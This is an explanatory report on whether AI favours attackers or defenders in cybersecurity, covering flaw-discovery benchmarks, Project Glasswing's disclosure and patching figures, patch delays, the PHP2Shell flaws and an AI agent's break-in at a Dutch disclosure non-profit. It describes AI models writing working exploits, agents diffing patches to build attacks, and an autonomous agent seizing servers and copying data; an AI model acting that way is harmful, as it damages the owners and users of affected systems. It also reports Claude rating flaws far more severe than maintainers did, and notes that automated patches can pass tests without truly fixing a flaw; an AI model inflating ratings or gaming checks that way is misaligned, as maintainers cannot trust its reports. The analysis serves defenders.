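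Open-weight models, which attackers can run privately, seem to be worse than closed models at finding software flaws for now. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on twelve core components of Windows, without access to the source code. The three open-weight models found 13 to 19 distinct flaws each, while the leading closed models found 25 to 116.

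Their experiment also shows how hard it is to recognize saturation. In the last third of its budget, the closed model GPT-6 Sol found 43 new flaws, nearly twice as many as in the middle third, so it was far from saturation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found only two more in its last third. A defender who used only DeepSeek might have concluded that the components had few flaws left, although other models were still finding them.

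### Why extra money may not buy protection

Some steps take a fixed time. Suppose a repair needs ten days of programming and then twenty days of testing that nobody can shorten. Doubling the number of programmers cuts the total from thirty days to twenty-five at best, and unlimited money would leave it at twenty. *Scaling Intelligence*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, observes that organizations built their patching and procurement cycles for human speed. They can redesign some of these cycles, but a vaccine developer still has to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond.

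Someone else may control a step that the defender depends on. A software company can pay to find and repair a flaw, but its customers decide when to install the repair. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why operators of power and water systems may leave flaws unrepaired for years or decades. Their systems have to run without interruption, the software's developer may have gone out of business, or other equipment may need the old version. More searching by the software company would not help these operators, but paying for replacement equipment or creating a legal duty to install repairs might.

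Owners may also have little reason to act. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that many companies spend little on security because they expect attackers to ignore them and because their customers bear much of the damage from a breach. These companies tend to raise spending sharply only after a successful attack. Cheap AI agents undermine the expectation of being ignored, because minor targets become worth attacking when the work no longer requires skilled staff.

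The surface may be too large to cover, as in the model with a million flaws. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so repairing it prevents few attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe regard this as the low-spending end of their curve. A defender in this position can shrink the surface instead of searching more of it. In the worked model with 1,000 flaws, 50 attacking searches and 1,000 defending ones, doubling the defender's searches reduces the attacker's usable finds from 18 to 6.6. Deleting half the code, and half the flaws with it, reduces them to 6.4. Lohn counts control over the digital terrain among the defender's natural advantages, and removing unneeded software is one way to exercise that control.

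Extra money also buys little if the defender spends it on the wrong step. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a fixed defense budget split between discovering and patching flaws. To withstand the widest range of attacker activity, the defender should split the budget so that the weaker of discovery and patching is as strong as possible, after allowing for new flaws that arrive. If a company already has a long list of unpatched flaws, a better AI tool for finding flaws would mostly make the list longer.

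### Weakest-link and best-shot protection

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished weakest-link protection from best-shot protection, which helps to show whose money matters. A sea wall around a low island is weakest-link protection if each resident builds a stretch, because the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. Best-shot protection depends on the best defender's performance. If several batteries fire at a single incoming missile, for example, one hit saves the whole city.

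Suppose ten defenders each have an independent 90% chance of stopping an attack. If only one has to succeed, the defense fails once in ten billion attacks. If all ten have to succeed, the defense holds only 35% of the time. Making the richest defender perfect would raise that to 39%, while improving all ten to 99% would raise it to 90%. When every defender has to succeed, the money should go to those furthest behind, who are often the least able to pay.

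Most domains contain both kinds of protection. Finding a flaw in a widely used program is best-shot, because one discovery lets the developer write a fix for everyone. Installing the fix is weakest-link wherever a single machine without it gives access to a whole network. In biology, one successful vaccine can protect people in every country. But if screening is voluntary, a buyer of dangerous DNA can look for the least careful manufacturer.

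The slogan that an attacker needs to succeed only once applies to a network with many separate entrances, which is a weakest-link problem. Successive barriers along one path, which Lohn counts as a disadvantage for attackers, are a best-shot defense because any one of them can stop the attack. A company with a large budget but thousands of entrances may therefore gain more from adding a barrier that every attacker has to pass, such as a second check before anyone can copy the customer database, than from inspecting each entrance again.

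### Whether the cost of running AI restrains small attackers

Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, which helps defenders who have a lot to protect. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that advanced AI could remove this advantage. The best results increasingly require a lot of computing each time a model runs, and models often do better when they run for longer. A defender would have to pay for that computing across its whole attack surface, while an attacker could spend the same amount on one promising part of it.

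The 204 searches in the experiment by Kim and colleagues cost $53,500 in AI fees, or about $260 each. If a company had a thousand programs of its own and each needed one such search, it would pay $260,000, while an attacker could pick one program and pay $260. But if the program is part of Windows, one search by Microsoft benefits every user, and the cost per user is negligible. The argument from running costs is therefore stronger for software that a single organization wrote for itself than for products that millions share.

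CNAS says the argument will matter most for well-resourced attackers. A small actor can't afford to run the most expensive model for weeks against a well-defended target. But according to CNAS, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, a search that costs $100,000 today would cost $1,000 in two years. The cost of running the model therefore delays small attackers more than it stops them, and the delay protects only systems whose owners use it to find and install fixes.

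Many targets gain no delay at all. The hacker who attacked more than 1,200 e-commerce sites spent only about $5,000, and Galea Curmi and Wilde found that strong cheap models could perform about as well as leading ones at a tenth of the cost. The searches of Windows found 146 previously unknown defects that still crashed a version released nine months later, at an average of under $400 each. Crashing Windows is not the same as breaking into it, and to use one of these defects an attacker would often need to be running a program on the machine already. Even so, AI fees seem to be a minor obstacle for a small actor content with an easy target.

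CNAS thinks AI tools have tended to help defenders so far, because defenders can use them to monitor large networks and respond at machine speed. It says rising running costs could change this.

### Published verdicts on the balance

Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI often "offense dominant", including in biology and critical infrastructure. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen, and the pathogen multiplies in the meantime. Infrastructure operators leave known flaws unfixed for the reasons given above. They make an exception for software that receives frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser. These verdicts rest mainly on delay and on who controls the repair, so they could hold even if defenders had far more money. They could change if somebody removed the delay, for example by replacing old equipment or detecting outbreaks much sooner.

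The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI in cybersecurity. It expects the answer to depend partly on who gets access to models, what research is funded and what standards apply to deployment. It also says there are no standard methods for checking the quality of AI tools, so hospitals and power companies are slow to adopt them, while attackers can use whatever works. This is compatible with the exception for Chrome, because a browser maker can test and deliver its own fixes, while a hospital usually depends on several suppliers.

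Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, doubts that technology changes the balance between attackers and defenders much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. War deaths per person showed almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, even though weapons changed enormously. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a visible rise in biological attacks. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence. He tentatively suggests that attackers also have to defend themselves, so a technology that favors attack or defense doesn't shift power much.

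Critics reply that these figures don't measure the offense-defense balance. Deaths in war depend largely on how many losses a country will accept before it gives up. People put valuable things online only if they can protect them, so weaker defenses would have led to a smaller internet rather than more ruined businesses. Modern encryption also clearly shifted the balance a long way towards defense. A private person can now use free software to protect messages that even governments can't decrypt directly, whereas state codebreaking teams once often succeeded in reading other states' messages.

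Tabarrok's argument is a good reason to doubt predictions that cybercrime will soon overwhelm everyone. Defenders have repeatedly spent more as threats grew, and the economy has been able to bear the damage. But this is evidence that resources have improved protection where losses were recoverable and defenders had time to adapt. Like Hanson's appeal to past data, it is much weaker evidence about a first engineered epidemic. Tabarrok's explanation also fits states better than small actors, because a lone attacker may have almost nothing to defend.

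A balance that is stable over centuries can still vary widely within that time. War deaths in Tabarrok's data range from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 people a year. If pandemic deaths rose a hundredfold before defenses caught up, an eventual return to normal would not make up for those deaths, so a threshold for the worst case would have to cover the years before that return.

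## Cyber defense: finding and repairing software flaws first

Software may be going through a period of this kind now. AI models find flaws much faster than people can check and repair them, and only a few companies have the best models. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that rivals could release comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. This head start helps defenders only if they repair the flaws in that time, so repair speed matters more than the number of flaws they find.

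### From discovery to a released patch

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free software library, to set up encrypted connections. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would let an attacker forge the certificates that software uses to recognize genuine websites. The model also wrote a working attack, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A criminal could have used the attack to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate to visitors. wolfSSL's developers have since patched the flaw.

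A flaw in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, usually goes through five steps before users can install a repair:

1. Discovery. A person or an AI model examines the code and reports a suspected flaw.
2. Validation. Somebody reproduces the problem and judges how much harm an attacker could do with it. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms for this.
3. Disclosure. The finder checks whether a fix already exists and sends a private report to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. By convention the finder keeps the details from the public for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.
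4. Repair. The maintainers design a change that closes the flaw without breaking the programs that depend on the code, and they test it.
5. Release. The maintainers publish the new version and often a security advisory.

AI has sped up discovery most, but it can also draft much of the work in the next three steps. Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to companies, estimates how likely each flaw is to be real, rates its severity, gives steps to reproduce it and writes instructions for a patch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*.

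People still decide whether to believe a report and whether to accept a change. Claude Security requires a human to approve every patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Dropping this restriction on defensive AI would probably save little time in open-source software, because maintainers would still want to read a stranger's change to code that millions of machines run.

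Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious bug found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. That average can only include bugs already patched, and most of the serious bugs Anthropic had reported by then were still open, so the typical wait is probably longer.

### What Project Glasswing found and what became of it

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. About 50 organizations got access at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. The partners scan their own software, and Anthropic scans open-source projects that much of the internet depends on.

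After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

According to Anthropic's May 2026 figures, Mythos Preview had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidate findings, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from the six outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these serious candidates. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

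Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day disclosure periods had not ended, some maintainers had probably patched bugs without announcing it, and Mythos Preview was adding work to an already overloaded system. Later figures show how much the first reason explains. The table compares the counts for all severity levels in May and November. The May counts come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November counts come from Anthropic's (2026) online dashboard.

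| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over that period, Anthropic found about 91 candidate flaws a day and reported 21 a day, while maintainers patched about 3 a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already reported, even if no more reports arrived.

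Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports by May but only 71% by November. Some of the unanswered reports are recent, but a drop would also be expected if maintainers had too many reports to read.

Findings also wait in a second queue before they reach maintainers. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of those the firms reviewed. Some of the others were bugs that somebody had already reported. Anthropic says many are real and are waiting because it and the firms lack capacity. It sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an outside check.

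Delay matters because other people can find the same flaws. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks which software flaws attackers use, estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its whole backlog at the pace it had kept until then (Garrity, 2026, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He pointed to a flaw in OpenSSL, another encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. By September he had found 18 cases in which a patch came before Anthropic's report (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). An attacker with a good model could presumably also find a flaw before Anthropic reports it.

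### Why the published counts disagree

A week after Anthropic's November update, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 217 fixed flaws, about a third of Anthropic's 629. Garrity, who wrote the analysis, counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of the flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On its dashboard, Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which it knows of a patch.

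Garrity's harshest criticism depends on which count is used. He writes that Anthropic's findings grew by nearly 12,000 between September and November while the number fixed grew by just 15. But the dashboard total, which he had quoted in September as 421, rose by 208 in the same period, so repairs were slow but had not stopped. The count of 217 is better evidence of poor record-keeping in Anthropic's public ledger than of so little patching by maintainers.

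Garrity also notes that entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Bugs that somebody else had already reported can appear among the 419 withdrawn entries instead. Garrity takes the increase as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first, but under this definition the duplicates are mostly evidence of careless sorting. Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings in November because many were duplicates, so some maintainers had probably received the same bug twice.

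Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are true positives deserves caution. That share includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could hardly ever reach the affected code. The percentage shows that the model rarely reports a bug that doesn't exist, but it doesn't show how many of the bugs are worth a maintainer's time. Claude's severity ratings are even less reliable. In September, Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

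By far the largest figure comes from a survey of Glasswing partners. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, including more than 33,000 rated high or critical. Only some of the partners answered the survey, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

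| Figure | What it counts | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | Flaws that surveyed partners say they verified, April to July | Mainly the partners' own |
| 37,966 | Suspected flaws before anyone has checked them | Open source |
| 629 | Reported flaws for which Anthropic knows of a patch | Open source |
| 217 | Ledger entries marked as fixed | Open source |
| 442 | Entries in the public CVE catalog credited to Anthropic | Any |

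These figures can't be meaningfully combined because they count different things. Dividing 217 by 129,000 would compare repairs in one set of programs with discoveries in another. Several headlines in effect divided 217 by 37,966, which counts tens of thousands of suspected flaws as maintainers' failures even though nobody had told the maintainers about them. The 442 entries in the CVE catalog, a public list of known software flaws, include work by Anthropic's researchers outside Glasswing, and a flaw in a company's internal system may never be listed there.

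The sources also have interests that may affect what they report. Anthropic sells a product that finds and patches flaws, so it benefits if people believe that AI can find huge numbers of dangerous ones. The Decoder remarks that the company is in effect selling protection against models like its own. VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers actually use, and this data looks more valuable if most flaws turn out not to matter. The partners who answered the survey chose what to reveal about their own security. Anthropic and its critics both accept that the models find many real flaws and that people have repaired only a small part of them, so these are the safest conclusions.

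Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, objected in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. For open-source software, Anthropic can answer the first objection with its ledger, which contains a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full report. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has altered the text. This doesn't prove that the flaw was serious, and the partners' 129,000 findings have no such record. The small rediscovery test described earlier is some evidence against Schneier's second claim.

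### Owners who repair their own code

Patch counts look much better where the organization that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release.

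Claude Security's results are similar. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day, compared with about 3 a day patched from Anthropic's reports to open-source projects. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the customers may have fixed many minor flaws and companies that pay for a scanner already want to repair their code. The main reason for the difference, according to Anthropic, is that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside.

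An organization that owns a program can skip many of the steps between finding a flaw and repairing it. Its staff know what the program should do, so they can recognize a false alarm quickly. They don't have to write a careful report to a stranger or wait for a reply, and a manager can move programmers from new features to repairs. When a volunteer maintains the program, that person may be the only one who understands the code, and nobody can order them to work faster.

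Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla pays people to maintain it. Many smaller open-source projects have no paid maintainers, even though large companies build their products on them. A bank that repairs every flaw in its own programs can still be open to attack through a free library that one volunteer maintains.

### Volunteers who receive reports from outside

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to report bugs more slowly. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

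Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, said in November that Anthropic had sent him 45 such reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). He rejected 19 of the 34 that VulnCheck's analysis covers as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. The other nine were awaiting assessment. An earlier test of Mythos on curl had produced five findings, of which one was a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug and three false alarms.

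Stenberg had confirmed six of the 25 reports he had decided on, or 24%, while Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. Both rates can be correct. The curl reports came through the OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that leaves checking to the maintainer, so no outside firm had removed the weak ones. Stenberg also applied a stricter test. A firm may confirm that a program behaves incorrectly, but a maintainer decides whether that behavior violates the program's security guarantees. Curl is also a single project and may differ from the other 679 that have received reports.

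Anthropic launched the OSS Scanner in October because it could not check findings fast enough. By then it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Maintainers can now request a scan and sort the results themselves, and Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. This removes a delay for projects with paid security staff, but it may only shift the backlog to volunteers. If each of Stenberg's 34 reports took two hours to assess, he would spend 68 hours on reports that have so far yielded six minor flaws.

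More money can help, depending on what it pays for. Anthropic has donated $4 million directly to open-source security organizations, and in August it announced a $35 million fund of Claude credits, which pay for more scanning and for automated patching. The credits don't directly pay maintainers to review patches, although organizations that receive them may take over some of that work. Since maintainers' time is the scarcest resource, money for wages might well produce more repairs than the same amount in credits.

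### Automated repair

AI could relieve maintainers by writing the patches as well as the reports. The best-known test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source programs. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

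That price suggests computing is no longer the main cost of repair. At $152 each, drafting patches for all roughly 4,460 open reports from Anthropic would cost under $700,000, about 2% of the credits in the new fund. This estimate is rough, because real flaws may be harder than planted ones and a competition task was not the same as a single repair. But even at ten times the price, the fund would cover the work several times over.

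Someone still has to verify that the patches are correct. A correct patch stops the original attack, leaves the program's normal functions intact and closes the flaw for every input an attacker might try. A computer can check the first condition by running the attack again, and much of the second by running the project's existing tests. The third is harder to check. Suppose a program crashes when a file's stated length is negative. A patch that rejects only the file used in the test would stop that crash and pass the existing tests, but an attacker could change a single number in the file and crash the program again.

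Competition organizers can check a repair against the flaw they planted, but a maintainer dealing with a newly discovered flaw has to work out its cause from the code. A human approved each of the 2,100 patches made with Claude Security, but the total alone doesn't show how many fixed the flaw completely.

A patch attached to each report would still save time, because reading a short change is usually quicker than designing one. How much time it saves depends on how often the patches are wrong. If one in ten is wrong and the maintainer can't tell which, all ten need a full review. If an automated check could catch nearly every wrong patch, the maintainer could review most patches only briefly. Better checks may therefore speed up repair more than models that write patches faster.

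### Two explanations for low exploitation

Attackers have so far used very few of the flaws that AI has helped defenders find. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only 2 of the 442 flaws that the CVE catalog credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers a larger group. Garrity combined his list of Anthropic's discoveries with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks AI-assisted discoveries. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the two lists, or 1.3%.

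VulnCheck compares this with a rate of 1.4% for all flaws and concludes that AI-discovered flaws are no more likely to attract attacks than others. The two rates measure somewhat different things. VulnCheck got the 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws newly known to be under attack by the number of flaws published in the same half-year. About 30% of those 495 had been public for more than a year. Few AI-discovered flaws are that old, so the 1.3% will probably rise as attackers get more time. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

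One explanation for the low numbers is that defenders find flaws, report them privately and patch them before attackers know about them. VulnCheck thinks that, for now, giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. Its data provides some support for this. Among flaws newly known to be under attack, the share that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026.

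But repairs can't explain why attackers have left the unrepaired flaws alone. Thousands of reported flaws have no patch, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked most of the candidate flaws it has found. Attacks also haven't become rarer overall, as the number of flaws newly known to be under attack was 10% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months.

The other explanation is that attackers don't need these flaws. The number of published flaws grew 45% from one half-year to the next, yet the number that attackers used within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025. If a shortage of flaws had been holding attackers back, the number they used should have risen with the supply. A third of the flaws newly under attack were in website management systems, many of them in add-ons for WordPress. The firewall intruders described earlier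 got in with weak passwords.

Attackers also care whether they can reach a flaw. The two flaws on Anthropic's list known to be under attack were in Ghost, a website publishing system, and Rejetto HTTP File Server, both of which people connect to the internet. Many others are in code such as the part of LibreOffice, a free office suite, that reads old image formats. To use one of those, an attacker has to persuade somebody to open a specially made file. Aviv Nahum, who heads Above Security, told Todd that attackers choose flaws for "reachability, economics, access, and operational value". His company sells protection against insiders, so he too has a reason to play down software flaws, but the pattern of attacks supports him.

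The second explanation fits the overall figures better. The first may still be true for programs like Firefox, whose owner repaired hundreds of flaws at once. For volunteer-maintained software, low exploitation is weak evidence that the defense is sufficient, because it may last only as long as attackers have easier targets. If more companies secure their passwords and website add-ons, or if AI makes it easy to turn an obscure bug into an attack, the backlog of unpatched flaws becomes more attractive to attackers. The typical delay between a flaw's publication and the first known attack has already fallen from 120 days to 80.

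None of these counts includes flaws that attackers find with their own models and keep secret. The criminal group that Google stopped in May had such a flaw, and outsiders learned of it only because Google was watching. Patching also creates a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maintainers changed. This makes the flaw easier to exploit on every machine that doesn't have the patch yet.

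## Cyber defense: installing repairs and containing intrusions

A patch protects a machine only once the owner has installed it, and until then the machine can be very cheap to attack. According to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026), the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tested an AI hacking tool called ARTEX in its laboratory, and the tool took over an outdated GitLab server in 35 minutes for €2. Companies use GitLab to store their source code.

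Slow patching does no harm if attackers take even longer to exploit the flaw. If attackers are faster, the system's owner may still be able to block the attack another way, or notice the intruder early and shut them out.

### How long machines stay unpatched

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches. In the 2026 edition, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to use. The 13,000 organizations in the study had fully patched only 26% of these, down from 38%.

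AI probably did not cause this decline, because the data end in October 2025, before AI models began finding flaws by the thousand. A growing workload is a better explanation. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the median organization had 16 of CISA's listed flaws to patch, up from 11. Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, organizations seem to have repaired about as many flaws as before and fallen behind because there were more of them. This calculation is rough, because the percentages describe all the organizations together and not the median one. If it is right, the flaws that AI is now finding will lower the percentage further unless patching becomes easier.

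A simple model shows what these delays mean for an attacker. Suppose the median time to patch is m days, and an unpatched machine is equally likely to get its patch on any given day. The share of machines still exposed t days after the patch comes out is then

0.5^(t/m).

| Median time to patch | Exposed after 1 day | Exposed after 7 days | Exposed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 98% | 89% | 62% |
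| 32 days | 98% | 86% | 52% |
| 2 days | 71% | 9% | under 0.01% |
| 12 hours | 25% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Against an attacker who strikes within a week, cutting the median patching time from 43 days back to 32 would hardly help, but cutting it to two days would remove about nine-tenths of the targets. An organization may therefore gain almost nothing by spending a little more on patching, but a great deal by changing how it patches, for example by letting most machines update themselves.

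The model assumes that every machine eventually gets the patch, which is too optimistic. The 43-day median can hardly include the flaws that organizations never finished repairing, about three-quarters of those on CISA's list. If 26% of machines were patched at the 43-day pace and the rest never were, 97% would still be exposed after a week. But Verizon's test is strict, because it counts a company that has patched 99 of its 100 machines as unfinished, although an intruder may need only the one left unpatched.

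### How soon attackers strike

Published estimates of how quickly attackers exploit flaws differ widely. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimates that in 2025 attacks began on average seven days before a patch was available, according to Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*. The average was one day before the patch in 2024 and 63 days after it in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). But the Zero Day Clock, an online tracker, puts the average at a week after disclosure in 2025 and a day after in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The security company Rapid7 reports a median of five days before a flaw enters CISA's catalog, and VulnCheck reports a typical delay of 80 days before the first known attack.

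These figures measure different things. Mandiant counts from the patch's release, and the Zero Day Clock counts from public disclosure. Rapid7 measures when CISA lists the flaw, which CISA does only after someone has seen an attack. The companies also see different attacks. Mandiant investigates serious break-ins, where previously unknown flaws are probably more common than in attacks overall.

Patches can still be useful when the average is negative. Suppose attackers use nine flaws five days after the patch and one flaw 115 days before it. The average is minus seven days, but fast patching would protect owners against nine of the ten. All these averages also leave out flaws that nobody attacks, and by Rapid7's count attackers used only 0.8% of those disclosed in 2025.

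Defenders nevertheless have less and less time to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes Google as saying that attackers now have AI agents compare the old and new versions of a program and write the attack. Gadget's *AI hacking has crossed over* (2026) reports that some governments have responded by requiring repairs within as little as 12 hours for the most critical systems on the internet.

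### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, attackers and defenders raced to reach the same two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Security researchers named the flaws PHP2Shell. When PHP ran out of memory while building a piece of data, its clean-up code treated the half-built data as complete. An attacker who carefully arranged the leftover data could run commands on the server without logging in.

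Defenders had a head start. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Calif built working attacks in early August, partly with AI tools from an OpenAI program for repairing open-source software. But the patch did not arrive until October 21. PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years without treating it as urgent, and they debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

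News of the flaws leaked shortly before the patch was released. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives a timeline based on the company's own traffic records and the PHP Foundation's account. On October 20 the flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate online, and PHP announced that it would release the patch a day early, at 14:00 UTC on October 21. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. Eight hours after that, and ten hours before the patch came out, Fastly saw the first scanning tool named after the flaws.

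At least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws earlier, though nobody knows how. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that one of Amazon's decoy servers, which record attacks, logged an attempt on October 17. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, then saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, said the first attempts came 19 minutes after disclosure, but that can be true only of attempts after the official announcement.

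No realistic patching speed would have been enough. Even with a median of 12 hours, 98% of servers would have been unpatched 19 minutes after the release. Other measures protected websites in the meantime:

- Cloudflare added a filter against the attack about nine hours before the announcement, including for customers who pay nothing.
- Many owners shut their sites until they could update them. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution.
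- Most servers place programs at random locations in memory each time they start, so an attack written for one location fails at another. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security thinks this is part of why most of the published attacks didn't work reliably, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026).

Millions of attempts caused little known damage in the first days. The PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attack, although IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026) reports that the security company Patchstack had confirmed several incidents. The number of attempts is also a poor guide to the danger, because about a third of the traffic Fastly recorded came from self-described defensive tools, such as checks for missing patches.

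The early calm may not last. Attackers did run commands on decoy servers, and Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, warned in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. VulnCheck's researchers have since combined the two flaws into an attack that gets around the random memory locations, according to Root.cz's Czech report *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026).

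Old servers will probably be at risk the longest. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. Root.cz cites a count of 34.4 million vulnerable installations on October 23, while IBTimes UK cites a scan that found only about 884,000 machines on PHP 8.1 or older. The two scans evidently counted different things, so the true number is uncertain. The reports also disagree about whether PHP issued fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1. Older versions have no official fix, so server owners have to move to a newer version, which may break their websites.

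### The attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure

Patching could not have prevented the break-in at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) a month earlier, because the attacker used two flaws that had no patch. DIVD is a non-profit whose staff, mostly volunteers, look for flaws and warn the owners of affected machines. On September 21, 2026, an AI agent entered through Zammad, the institute's help desk software. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), the agent had full control of the server within seconds. It then reached other services and copied data.

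The agent was fast but clumsy, and the institute called the attack "loud and very very messy". The agent spoiled its own attempt to eavesdrop on network traffic by guessing passwords at the same time. It also left long code comments explaining its actions, which investigators found useful. Nobody has established who ran the agent, or whether the attack was a crime or a test of what the agent could do.

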